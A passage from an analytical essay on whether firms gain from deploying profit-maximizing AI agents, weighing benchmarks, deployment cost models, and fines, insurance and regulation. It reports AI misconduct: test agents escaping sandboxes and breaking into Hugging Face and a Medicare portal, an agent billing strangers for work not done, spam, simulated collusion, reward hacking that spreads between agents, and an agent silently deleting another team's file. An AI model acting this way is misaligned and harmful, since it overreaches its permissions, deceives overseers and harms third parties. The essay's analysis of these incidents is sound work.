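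The broken price agreement shows one way such earnings disappear. Suppose 300 customers each buy one bottle from the cheapest machine, and divide evenly between the three machines if prices are equal. At $2.15, each machine sells 100 bottles at a margin of 65 cents and earns $65. If one agent cuts its price to $2.14, its machine sells all 300 bottles and earns $192, while the others earn nothing. But the other agents can cut their prices too. If the price war ends with all three machines at $1.60, each earns $10, so the agent that started it is worse off than if it had kept the agreement.

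These rivals were already maximizing agents, so the lower balances don't show how one maximizing agent would do against restrained firms. It might take most of their customers, but they might also be less willing to join a cartel, which would remove a source of income available in the Arena. Competing also puts more machines at the location than working alone does, which would reduce earnings per machine whatever the agents' goals.

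### With real customers

Andon Labs has since moved from simulated customers to real ones with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI models invent businesses and compete to make the most profit. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) recounts that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Each business had a bank account, a website and a way to take payments. The rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

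All fifteen AI-run businesses lost money. The Claude businesses made eleven sales and lost $203 on average, and the Gemini businesses made one sale and lost $256. The GPT-6.2 Astra businesses made no sales but lost the least, $89 on average. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs said that Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, based more on pessimism than on data. So an instruction to maximize profit produced an agent that hardly tried. This kept losses lowest over 77 hours, but it would never work for a business that needs months to find customers.

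Agents with fewer restrictions did no better. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to "make as much money as possible" in 72 hours. They sent 2,797 spam emails and had no revenue. One of them, Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once, so the experiment does not show whether the fraud would have made money.

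In an earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours to "grow" an existing phone app as much as possible. The app went from 61 users to 66, and the experiment lost $447.

Few firms would copy such agents. But three days is very short for a new business, and starting one is harder than the task in the manufacturer's example, where the agent takes over an established purchasing budget and its savings appear on the next invoice. The results are weak evidence about whether maximizing is profitable in routine work for a company that already has customers and suppliers.

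The Vending-Bench score leaves out the cost of running the agent. A simulated year cost $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees shrinks Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381. An agent with no stopping point keeps incurring such costs as long as it looks for improvements, which reduces G even when nothing goes wrong.

### Competing for an audience

El and Zou's experiment comes closer to measuring G, because it compares the same models with and without optimization for competitive success. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign messages for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories, each based on factual material such as a product description. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the audience. It took on a range of personas, read competing messages, explained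 its reactions and chose the message it preferred.

El and Zou trained the writers on these choices in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model writes several messages, the audience picks a winner, and the model learns to imitate it. Text feedback adds the audience's explanations, so the model also learns to predict what readers will think of a message. A separate AI judge then checked the resulting messages for misconduct, such as claims the product description did not support.

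| Contest | Gain from training | Rise in misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models became less honest even though they were instructed to stay truthful. The misconduct figures are increases over the rate before training, so 188.6% more disinformation means nearly three times as much, which could still be a small share of all posts. The results also don't show how much of the gain came from deception. Training may have won customers by making the pitches livelier, and made them less accurate as a side effect. In that case, a firm could filter out the false claims and keep most of the extra sales.

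The contest ends when the audience chooses a message, so the audience never learns that it was deceived. It receives no product that could disappoint it, and it has no chance to demand a refund or refuse to buy again. The experiment therefore estimates G when L is zero.

To see how large L would need to be, suppose a shop makes 10,000 sales a year at a profit of $10 each, and 10% of its buyers have read a deceptive pitch. Training brings 630 more sales, which add $6,300 in profit. If the deceptive share rises by 14%, to 11.4%, about 1,212 of the 10,630 buyers have read a deceptive pitch, 212 more than before. Each of those 212 would have to cost the shop about $30, or three times the profit on a sale, to cancel the gain. An expensive return or a lost regular customer could cost that much. If most buyers never noticed or never complained, the shop would earn more overall.

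This reasoning applies best to businesses that sell by persuasion, particularly to customers who buy once. It applies less well to the manufacturer, because its suppliers deal with it every month and can compare what its agent says with what it does. Results from small models writing single messages to a simulated audience also can't show how a stronger agent would behave over a year of sales.

### Petrol stations in Germany

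Assad and colleagues studied the prices that German petrol stations charged real customers. The stations must report every price change to a public transparency unit, so the economists had detailed records from almost the whole market. Automatic pricing software became widely available there around 2017. Stations did not announce when they adopted it, so the economists looked for sudden changes in how often each station adjusted its prices, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a nearby rival. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time.

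A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because a station might buy the software when its local market is changing for other reasons. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions made by brand headquarters. When a brand rolls the software out across its network, each of its stations becomes more likely to adopt it for reasons that have little to do with local conditions.

Adoption raised margins, the difference between the retail and wholesale price, by 9% on average, but only for stations with local competition. Stations without a competitor gained nothing. In markets with exactly two stations, the effect depended on both:

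| Stations using the software | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One | None |
| Both | 28% higher |

If both stations began with a margin of 8 cents a litre, it would rise to about 10.2 cents after both adopted the algorithms, and a driver would pay just over a euro more for 50 litres. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted them. Assad and colleagues take this delay as a sign that the algorithms had gradually learned not to undercut each other. Nothing suggests that the algorithms made an agreement like the ones in the Arena's emails.

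For a restraint norm, this differs from a case where a defector wins at its rivals' expense. The lone adopter got no higher margin, so the study provides no evidence of an early advantage that would force its competitor to follow. But once one station had adopted, its competitor could expect both to gain if it adopted too. D was about zero for a single adopter and positive for two, so adoption is self-reinforcing if firms get past that first step. Drivers paid for the gain, and none lost enough on one tank to have much reason to protest.

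The price records did not include how much petrol each station sold. A lone adopter with unchanged margins could still have earned more by attracting extra customers at the right times of day, so its true D may have been above zero. The study also compares software with older ways of setting prices that had no bounded goal in the sense used here. A manager setting prices by hand may have wanted as much profit as possible but been slower to achieve it. The German evidence is therefore about what happens when competitors automate, and it applies to maximizing agents to the extent that they also learn to respond to one another's prices.

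### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares otherwise identical agents with unlimited and limited goals, but Vending-Bench could do so with little change. An experimenter could run three copies of the same model in the Arena and vary the number of maximizers from none to three. The maximizers would be told to maximize their balance, and the others to reach a set balance and then only keep the machine stocked. Comparing a model's earnings under each instruction would give D for the first, second and third defector, if the simulation charged agents realistically for broken agreements, unpaid refunds and fraud. The experimenter could also record the losses of customers, suppliers and restrained rivals to separate external losses from the defector's own.

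The answer would depend heavily on the target the experimenter set. GPT-6 Astra gained $15,015 in its simulated year, or about $41 a day. If it earned money at an even rate and stopped completely at a balance of $5,000, it would finish around day 110 and give up more than $10,000. With a target of $15,000, it would give up about $500. Both are limited-ambition agents, but a firm would gain about twenty times more by defecting from the lower target. A norm that let firms choose ambitious targets would cost them less to follow, but it would also permit most of what a maximizing agent does.

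Limiting how an agent earns money could reduce profits less than limiting how much it earns. A firm could let its agent earn as much as possible in a fixed period with a fixed budget, but require it to pay refunds, quote real prices and refuse to join cartels. Astra earned $15,515 without lying, which is the most encouraging evidence for this kind of restraint. But nobody knows what the same model would have earned if it had been willing to lie, so the result doesn't prove that such limits leave profits unchanged.

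Developers already impose some of these limits. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, although its instructions set no limit on profit, and Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. A deployer that removes the limit from its agent's goal may therefore gain less than it expects, because the model still refuses some of the most profitable methods. The deployer could switch to a less scrupulous model, but GPT-6 Astra's lead over its more dishonest rivals suggests that such a model might be less capable.

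## Do errors and accidents cost the deployer enough to stop it?

On August 1, 2012, a software error at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent four million unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. Knight had been trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it did not own, according to the regulator, quoted by Courthouse News. These positions cost Knight more than $460 million and nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

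Knight's trading loss is an unusually clear case of an error that hurt the firm responsible for it. The loss came so quickly that its cause was obvious, it was large enough to threaten the firm's survival, and it was Knight's own money. It was also about 38 times the fine, which came more than a year later. Knight could have prevented the loss. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that an internal system had sent staff 97 automated emails about the error before the market opened, and that Knight did not act on them that day.

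Knight's program was not a maximizing agent. It continued far past the end of its task, and a limited-ambition agent with a faulty stopping rule could fail in the same way. Trading is also unusual because the loss from every mistake shows up within seconds. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent orders the wrong valves, the losses may appear weeks later, spread over a halted production line, a rushed replacement and a few angry customers. Knight's competitors also had reason to respond by checking their controls, which is much cheaper than giving up automated trading.

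### Supervision as an alternative to restraint

A deployer whose agent makes expensive mistakes can give it a bounded goal, or keep the unlimited goal and pay people to catch the mistakes. Suppose the manufacturer's maximizing agent brings in an extra $3 million a year but makes ten serious errors a year, each costing $400,000 in repairs, downtime and lost output. L is then $4 million, and the manufacturer loses $1 million a year by defecting. If reviewers who cost $1 million a year catch eight of the ten errors, the other two cost $800,000. L, including the cost of the reviewers, falls to $1.8 million, and the manufacturer gains $1.2 million a year by defecting.

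More generally, a supervised defector comes out ahead if

G > s + (1 − r)A,

where s is the cost of supervision, A is what accidents would cost without it, and r is the share of that cost that supervision prevents. Accidents make the firm give up only if no affordable form of supervision satisfies this condition. Supervision may also reduce G, since an agent that waits for a human to approve each order will miss some bargains. But the firm has an obvious reason to look for a cheaper way to supervise, and it can use AI for that too.

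### Accidents during tests

The most expensive agent accidents of 2026 happened at the companies that build the models. In July, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test answers.

OpenAI bore a substantial part of the cost. It spent 3 million hours of processor time investigating, which *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) values at between $4 million and $15 million, with $7 million a safe guess. Some of this may have come out of the existing research budget, in which case the investigation delayed other research. OpenAI (2026) said that it had imposed strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" and had deactivated a research prototype that took part in the breach. It also paused some aspects of training for two weeks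 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (Reuters, 2026) reports that some of its largest planned training runs were still on hold in mid-August.

Other costs may last longer. Darth Sahara's report for the Russian technology site iXBT, *OpenAI замедлила обучение своих сильнейших моделей на две недели* (2026), put the extra computing spent on oversight at 20%. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) that by November OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models, including every internal use that involved tools. Forlini adds that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so its handling of the breach could affect the price. A small change in its valuation could easily exceed the cost of the investigation.

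Hugging Face also bore the cost of detecting the intrusion, stopping it and reconstructing what had happened, which the $7 million estimate excludes. The models had also used four accounts on other services. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for a response that included $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, about fourteen times Forlini's best guess at the cost of OpenAI's investigation. The $100 million isn't an estimate of the damage, but it suggests how far apart the two companies' views of an adequate response might be.

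OpenAI could have acted earlier. It saw models escaping their test environment in late May but let the evaluation run, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Knight similarly failed to act on its 97 emails. If near misses don't harm the deployer, they may not change its behavior, and the first accident that does harm it could be very large.

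The breach made OpenAI slow down and spend more on control, but the company kept building ambitious agents. By November, four months later, it had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The supervision inequality would predict this for a company with a great deal to gain.

Anthropic's accidents had a similar outcome. After the Hugging Face breach, it searched its records and found three cases in which Claude models had reached real outside systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, its September 2026 review, covered four. The intrusions affected the owners of those systems, and Anthropic paid for the investigation. In October, after finding that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It did so even though it judged the impact of those actions minimal and the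 suspension makes it harder to test agents under realistic conditions. A company can therefore lose more from an accident than anyone else does, at least if it depends on a reputation for safety.

These cases are better evidence about who bears the harm from accidents than about how often a business should expect them. OpenAI had deliberately weakened its models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and was testing them on the skill they misused. The models also had a bounded goal, which was to solve a set problem, but that did not prevent the breach without an effective limit on the means they could use. Few deployers are watched as closely as OpenAI. If a manufacturer's agent had broken into a small supplier's systems, the supplier might never have found out whose agent it was.

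### Smaller errors

Most deployers will face much less dramatic agent errors. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, mainly from sites where programmers discuss their work. An AI classifier rated the harm in each case.

| Harm | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Minor, recoverable | 1,373 | 38.1% |
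| Significant cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
| Irreversible or critical | 121 | 3.4% |
| Unrated | 27 | 0.7% |

Nearly four-fifths of the complaints involved little or no harm, which would deter almost no one. But the average cost may depend mostly on the rare severe cases. If a minor incident costs $100, a significant one $5,000 and a severe one $100,000, the average complaint costs about $4,200. Severe incidents account for almost 80% of the total cost, although only one complaint in thirty is severe.

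This makes it hard for a firm to learn from its own experience. If each incident independently had a 3.4% chance of being severe, about half of the firms with twenty incidents would never have seen a severe one. These firms could reasonably conclude from their records that agent errors cost little. They would be underestimating L only because they had been lucky, and they would be the firms most willing to remove the remaining limits from their agents.

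The most common label was "overeagerness", on 43.4% of the reports. That fits the worry about agents that don't stop when they should, but the reports don't compare bounded with unbounded instructions, and nobody has verified them. The figures also can't give an accident rate, because people post more readily about surprising failures than dull ones, and the number of tasks agents completed without trouble is unknown.

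Abandoned projects would be better evidence of deterrence than complaints, because people who complain about an agent may keep using it. We would still need to know why each firm gave up. If a company drops an agent because it saved too little money, G was small, and the decision is not evidence about the effect of accidents. If a company drops an agent after a costly error, it might replace it with a different maximizing agent and so continue to defect.

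### Do reliable models win customers?

Accidents could also restrain developers through the market, if businesses avoided models that misbehave. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that should make models easier to compare on this. One of the tests measures reward hacking, which means using a shortcut to satisfy a task's scoring without doing the task properly. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. At the high end, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

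Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test that puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store that several teams of programmers shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. The company itself would bear the loss, but the team that deployed the agent would have gained the space it wanted while its colleagues dealt with the missing file. So even inside one company, the people who choose an agent may not be the ones harmed by its mistakes.

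The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the most commercially successful AI developers. This is only weak evidence that reliability helps a developer sell its models. Google is also commercially successful, yet its Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst result. Money could just as well lead to reliability, because a richer developer can afford more safety training. Customers also choose models for their price, speed and skill.

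Andon Labs' business tests of six models in the tracker are a rough check on whether more reliable models make more profit. Three ran the simulated vending machine, and the other three started real businesses.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Business test | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | Simulated | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | Simulated | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Simulated | $10,537 |
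| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Real | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Real | −$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Real | −$256 |

The model that cheated least in the simulated businesses also earned least, but in the real businesses the models that cheated less lost less. Chance alone would put three models in that order one time in six, and GPT-6.2 Astra kept its losses down largely by doing very little. Six models and two quite different tests are not enough to establish whether cheating raises or lowers earnings. To find out whether businesses leave unreliable suppliers, someone would have to follow the same customers over time, record the errors they met and the prices they paid, and ask those who switched why.

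The cheating rates are uncertain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. He også notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest on a different test, of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests but also sells private ones to AI developers.

The UK's AI Security Institute gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models a set of hacking exercises. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). These models were older than the leaders in Gray Swan's test, so the higher rates may reflect the models, the tasks or both. The deployer's instructions also affect how often models cheat. On another set of hacking tasks,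 strict warnings cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though they made four of the 22 models cheat more (Kouremetis, 2026, *Every Model Cheats*).

Testing agents one at a time can also understate the risk to a firm that runs many. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so: 94% did if the teammate's cheat had been accepted, and 34% did even if an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A firm that catches one cheat may therefore have to check every agent that saw it, which raises the cost of supervision as the firm deploys more agents.

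How much a cheating rate matters to a buyer depends on the cost of each cheat. Suppose a firm could expect Gray Swan's rates in its own work, and spent an average of $50 repairing the damage whenever an agent cheated. Repairs would then cost 40 cents per task with GPT-6.2 Astra and $31.40 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. To be worth choosing, Gemini would have to save or earn the firm $31 more per task in other ways, which is a lot for a routine task. But if the firm never notices most of the cheating, or someone else bears the damage, the two models will look much the same and the firm may choose the cheaper one.

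### Competition and safety spending

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examines how much competing firms would spend to prevent ordinary AI errors. The paper assumes that one provider supplies an AI model to at least two firms that sell similar products, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The AI lowers each agency's running costs, but the chatbot occasionally gives a customer bad legal advice, which damages the agency's reputation or leads to a penalty.

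First the provider decides how much safety training to pay for. It then bargains with each agency over a fee, after which the agencies can pay for extra safety training of their own. Finally they compete for customers by deciding how much to sell. An agency's cost per sale is

a + b / S^β,

where S is the total amount of safety training, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b reflects how expensive errors are, and β reflects how quickly training reduces them. Each agency balances the expected losses against the price of more training. If λ is the price of one unit and A measures how strongly the agency's profit depends on its cost per sale, the agency aims for

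S = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β)).

It makes up any shortfall between this level and what the provider has already supplied.

The main result is that competing agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the profits of the whole industry. An agency with fewer errors has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. That is a gain for the agency, but the industry as a whole merely moves those customers around. The size of the effect depends on the number of firms, m, and on how similar their products are, which Tsoy measures with a number γ between 0 and 1. Dividing A by its value in an industry that coordinates to maximize total profit gives

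(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ).

For five agencies with γ = 0.8, this is about 3.7. If β is 1, each agency then aims for about 1.9 times the level of safety that the coordinated industry would choose. With two agencies and γ = 0.5, each aims for about 15% more safety than the coordinated industry would.

Competition makes agencies spend more on safety than they would by agreement, but more competition doesn't always produce more safety. Additional rivals reduce each agency's sales, so a safety improvement saves it less money. With γ = 0.8 and β = 1, each of five agencies aims for about 20% less safety than each of two would.

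The provider may instead invest too little in safety training, because the training helps every agency at once but the provider receives only part of the benefit, through higher fees. In the simplest case, where the agencies pay by subscription and also invest for themselves, the provider chooses φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the amount that would be best for the industry, where φ is its bargaining power and ρ describes how well its general training carries over to the agencies' particular tasks. If both are 0.5, the provider supplies a quarter of the ideal amount. The agencies would collectively gain by paying for more, but negotiating fees separately doesn't lead them to do so.

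The extra spending by deployers has mixed implications for a restraint norm. It supports the claim that firms take accidents seriously when they bear the costs themselves. But Tsoy's firms respond to accidents by training the AI better and continuing to use it. A defector that did the same would lower its L and make its maximizing agent more profitable to keep. Bystanders would benefit only where the measures that protect the firm also protect them.

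Underinvestment by the provider doesn't clearly put defectors at a disadvantage either. If a flaw in a shared model makes every purchasing agent misread invoices, restrained manufacturers lose money along with the one that defected. D includes only the extra losses from maximizing, so an error that is equally likely and equally costly whether or not the agent maximizes doesn't change D. The flaw discourages defection only if a maximizing agent runs into it more often or does more damage as a result.

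Tsoy also assumes that no firm gains enough of an advantage from AI to drive the others out, and that additional safety training never makes the model less useful. A bounded goal, by contrast, reduces earnings by design, so a firm might eagerly invest in safety training but refuse to bound its agents' goals.

The model leaves out catastrophes by design, and there the link between accidents and restraint is weakest. Knight's shareholders nearly lost everything, and they would not have borne any loss beyond that. Suppose the manufacturer is worth $50 million and its maximizing agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion disaster. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the owners can lose at most $50 million, so their expected loss is $500,000 a year. If the agent earns them an extra $3 million a year, they will keep it running.

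## Do backlash and sanctions fall on the defector?

The manufacturer's owners can ignore most of the harm their agent might do to others, unless someone makes them pay for it. The economist Gary Becker worked out how large that payment has to be in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In Becker's theory, an offender compares the expected gain from an offence with the expected punishment. If a sanction of size F follows with probability p, it deters a firm that cares only about expected profit when

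pF > D,

where D is the net advantage of defecting before any sanction. At its most profitable setting, the manufacturer's maximizing agent brought in a D of $4 million a year. If the manufacturer has a 20% chance each year of a $10 million fine, it should expect to lose $2 million, so it will carry on. At 50%, the expected fine is $5 million and it will stop.

An offender's wealth limits how far a state can rely on heavy fines instead of frequent detection. Becker's condition seems to favour catching few offenders and fining them heavily, because inspectors are expensive and a bigger fine costs the state almost nothing. But with a 1% chance of detection, deterring the manufacturer would take a fine above $400 million, and the whole company is worth only $50 million.

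### A firm cannot pay more than it owns

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). People and firms that can't pay in full for the harm they cause take too little care, and they take up dangerous activities too readily. If W is what the firm owns, the deterrence condition becomes

p × min(F, W) > D.

No fine is large enough to deter the manufacturer unless the yearly chance of paying it exceeds 8% ($4 million divided by $50 million).

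A fine that follows an accident is weaker still, because the accident uses up some of the money that could pay it. The manufacturer's agent has a 10% chance each year of bankrupting a supplier and halting production, at a cost of $20 million. That leaves $30 million for a court to take. Taking all of it would raise the expected loss by only $3 million a year, and D would still be $1 million.

The largest harms are the least deterred because the owners can lose at most $50 million. Shavell discussed requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance, enforcing safety rules before any harm occurs, and holding managers personally liable under criminal law. The leading AI developers are rich enough to pay almost any ordinary fine, so for them deterrence more often fails because p is low. A small deployer can have both too few assets and a low p.

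### Do customers leave?

Customers can punish a company without proving anything in court. Ramp, a payments company, uses spending data from more than 70,000 businesses to track which AI suppliers they pay. In May 2026, Anthropic's share was 41% and OpenAI's was 39.5%, according to Ramp figures reported by MEXC. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that OpenAI's share rose slightly to 39.7% in July, when the company disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's share reached 43.5% that month. Anthropic then disclosed intrusions by its own models, and its share was 43.8% in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

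These shares count a business that pays $20 a month the same as one that pays millions, so they could miss large customers that cut their spending. They also don't measure how much faster the companies would have grown without the breaches. Still, they show no sign of a boycott. The breaches harmed outsiders rather than customers, who would have had more reason to leave if they had lost their own files.

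Businesses seem to care more about price and performance. Analysts and investors considered these the main influences on which model a client chose, the Financial Times' Hammond (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Safety measures can even drive customers away. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could detect attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged the commercial cost of this requirement in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

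Opinion polls show more hostility to AI than spending does. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast. But this unease doesn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones, let alone a manufacturer that uses a maximizing agent from a competitor that uses a limited one. It can cost a particular firm money only if voters, journalists or customers direct it at that firm.

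### Insurers that refuse to cover AI

Insurance can make defection cheaper. Suppose the manufacturer has a policy that repays 80% of the $20 million loss, at a premium that doesn't depend on how it uses AI. Its expected accident cost at the most profitable setting falls from $2 million a year to $400,000. If the insurer then excludes losses caused by AI, the manufacturer's expected cost returns to $2 million a year.

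In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. WR Berkley's proposed wording covered "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to apply its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, also prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that became available in January 2026.

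A blanket insurance exclusion is a poor way to support a norm of restraint. It removes cover from both a manufacturer that tells its agent to stop at a 5% saving and one that sets no limit. It increases D's accident costs more for the firm with the riskier agent, but neither firm gets a discount for restraint. If a defector is too poor to compensate its victims, removing its insurance leaves the victims with nothing, while the owners' losses remain capped.

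Insurers would encourage restraint more if they checked what each agent was allowed to do and set premiums accordingly. Shavell's argument for compulsory insurance depends on insurers being able to observe how careful their customers are and charge more for carelessness. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. To reward limited-ambition agents, an insurer would also have to find out whether the agent has any instruction to stop.

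### The Medicare breach

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the aftermath using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

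OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of past agent runs. The company waited until September 10, 83 days after the breach, to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It emailed an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. The agency's staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

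Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's Sam Altman about the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). Three other government systems may also have been compromised. Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast.

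On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans a dedicated AI safety regulator, outside testing of models and a duty to report serious incidents quickly. Williams (2026), in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, adds that the regulator could impose "significant penalties", and that the review suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from causing harm. The legislation is due in 2027.

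None of this had yet led to a fine or prosecution for OpenAI. Several experts had called for charges, but when a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped them because it hadn't technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. He had also called the breach's direct effects minor. The planned law will apply to AI developers generally, so it will burden both OpenAI and competitors whose agents never entered an Australian government system.

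The Australian government also has reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, called OpenAI's initial disclosure inadequate and asked for meaningful consequences for harmful conduct. But it also recommended staff exchanges with leading AI companies and wanted them to establish research and training in Australia, partly to increase the government's leverage over them. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the main lesson was that Australia had to work closely with these companies, according to The Next Web's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026).

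OpenAI found the breach in its own records, and nobody in Canberra knew about it until OpenAI sent the email. If governments depend on companies to report themselves, a heavy fine for the breach can backfire by making silence more attractive. Let R be the fine for a breach that a company reports, C the fine for one that it conceals, and q the chance that someone discovers the concealment. Reporting is cheaper only if

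R < qC.

If R is $10 million and q is 5%, the fine for concealment has to exceed $200 million. The review's proposed mandatory reporting deadlines would help only if the penalty for missing one is far larger than the penalty for the original mistake.

### How large could a European fine be?

The EU already has powers like those Australia is planning. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's breaches. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

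Bloomberg's sources said formal investigations could follow in December or January. They argued that the breaches may amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research activities and both companies' models got out during tests, as Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Until the Commission or a court settles this, p is hard to estimate even for a breach the company has admitted.

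The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million and equals about eleven days' sales. Hammond's figures for the two leading developers indicate how large their fines could be.

| Developer | Yearly sales | Maximum fine | Fine as share of current yearly sales |
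|---|---|---|---|
| Invented small developer | €20m | €15m | 75% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 rate | $40bn | $1.2bn | 3% |
| Anthropic, July 2026 rate | $65bn | $1.95bn | 3% |
| Anthropic, rate at start of 2026 | about $9bn | about $280m | 0.4% |

The last row matters because the Act bases its maximum fine on turnover in the preceding financial year, and Anthropic's revenue had grown almost sevenfold since January. A fine based on 2025 turnover could not exceed about $280 million, less than two days' sales at the July rate. A decision in 2027 would use 2026 turnover, so the fine could be several times as large. The faster a company grows, the smaller a fine based on last year's sales is relative to its current sales.

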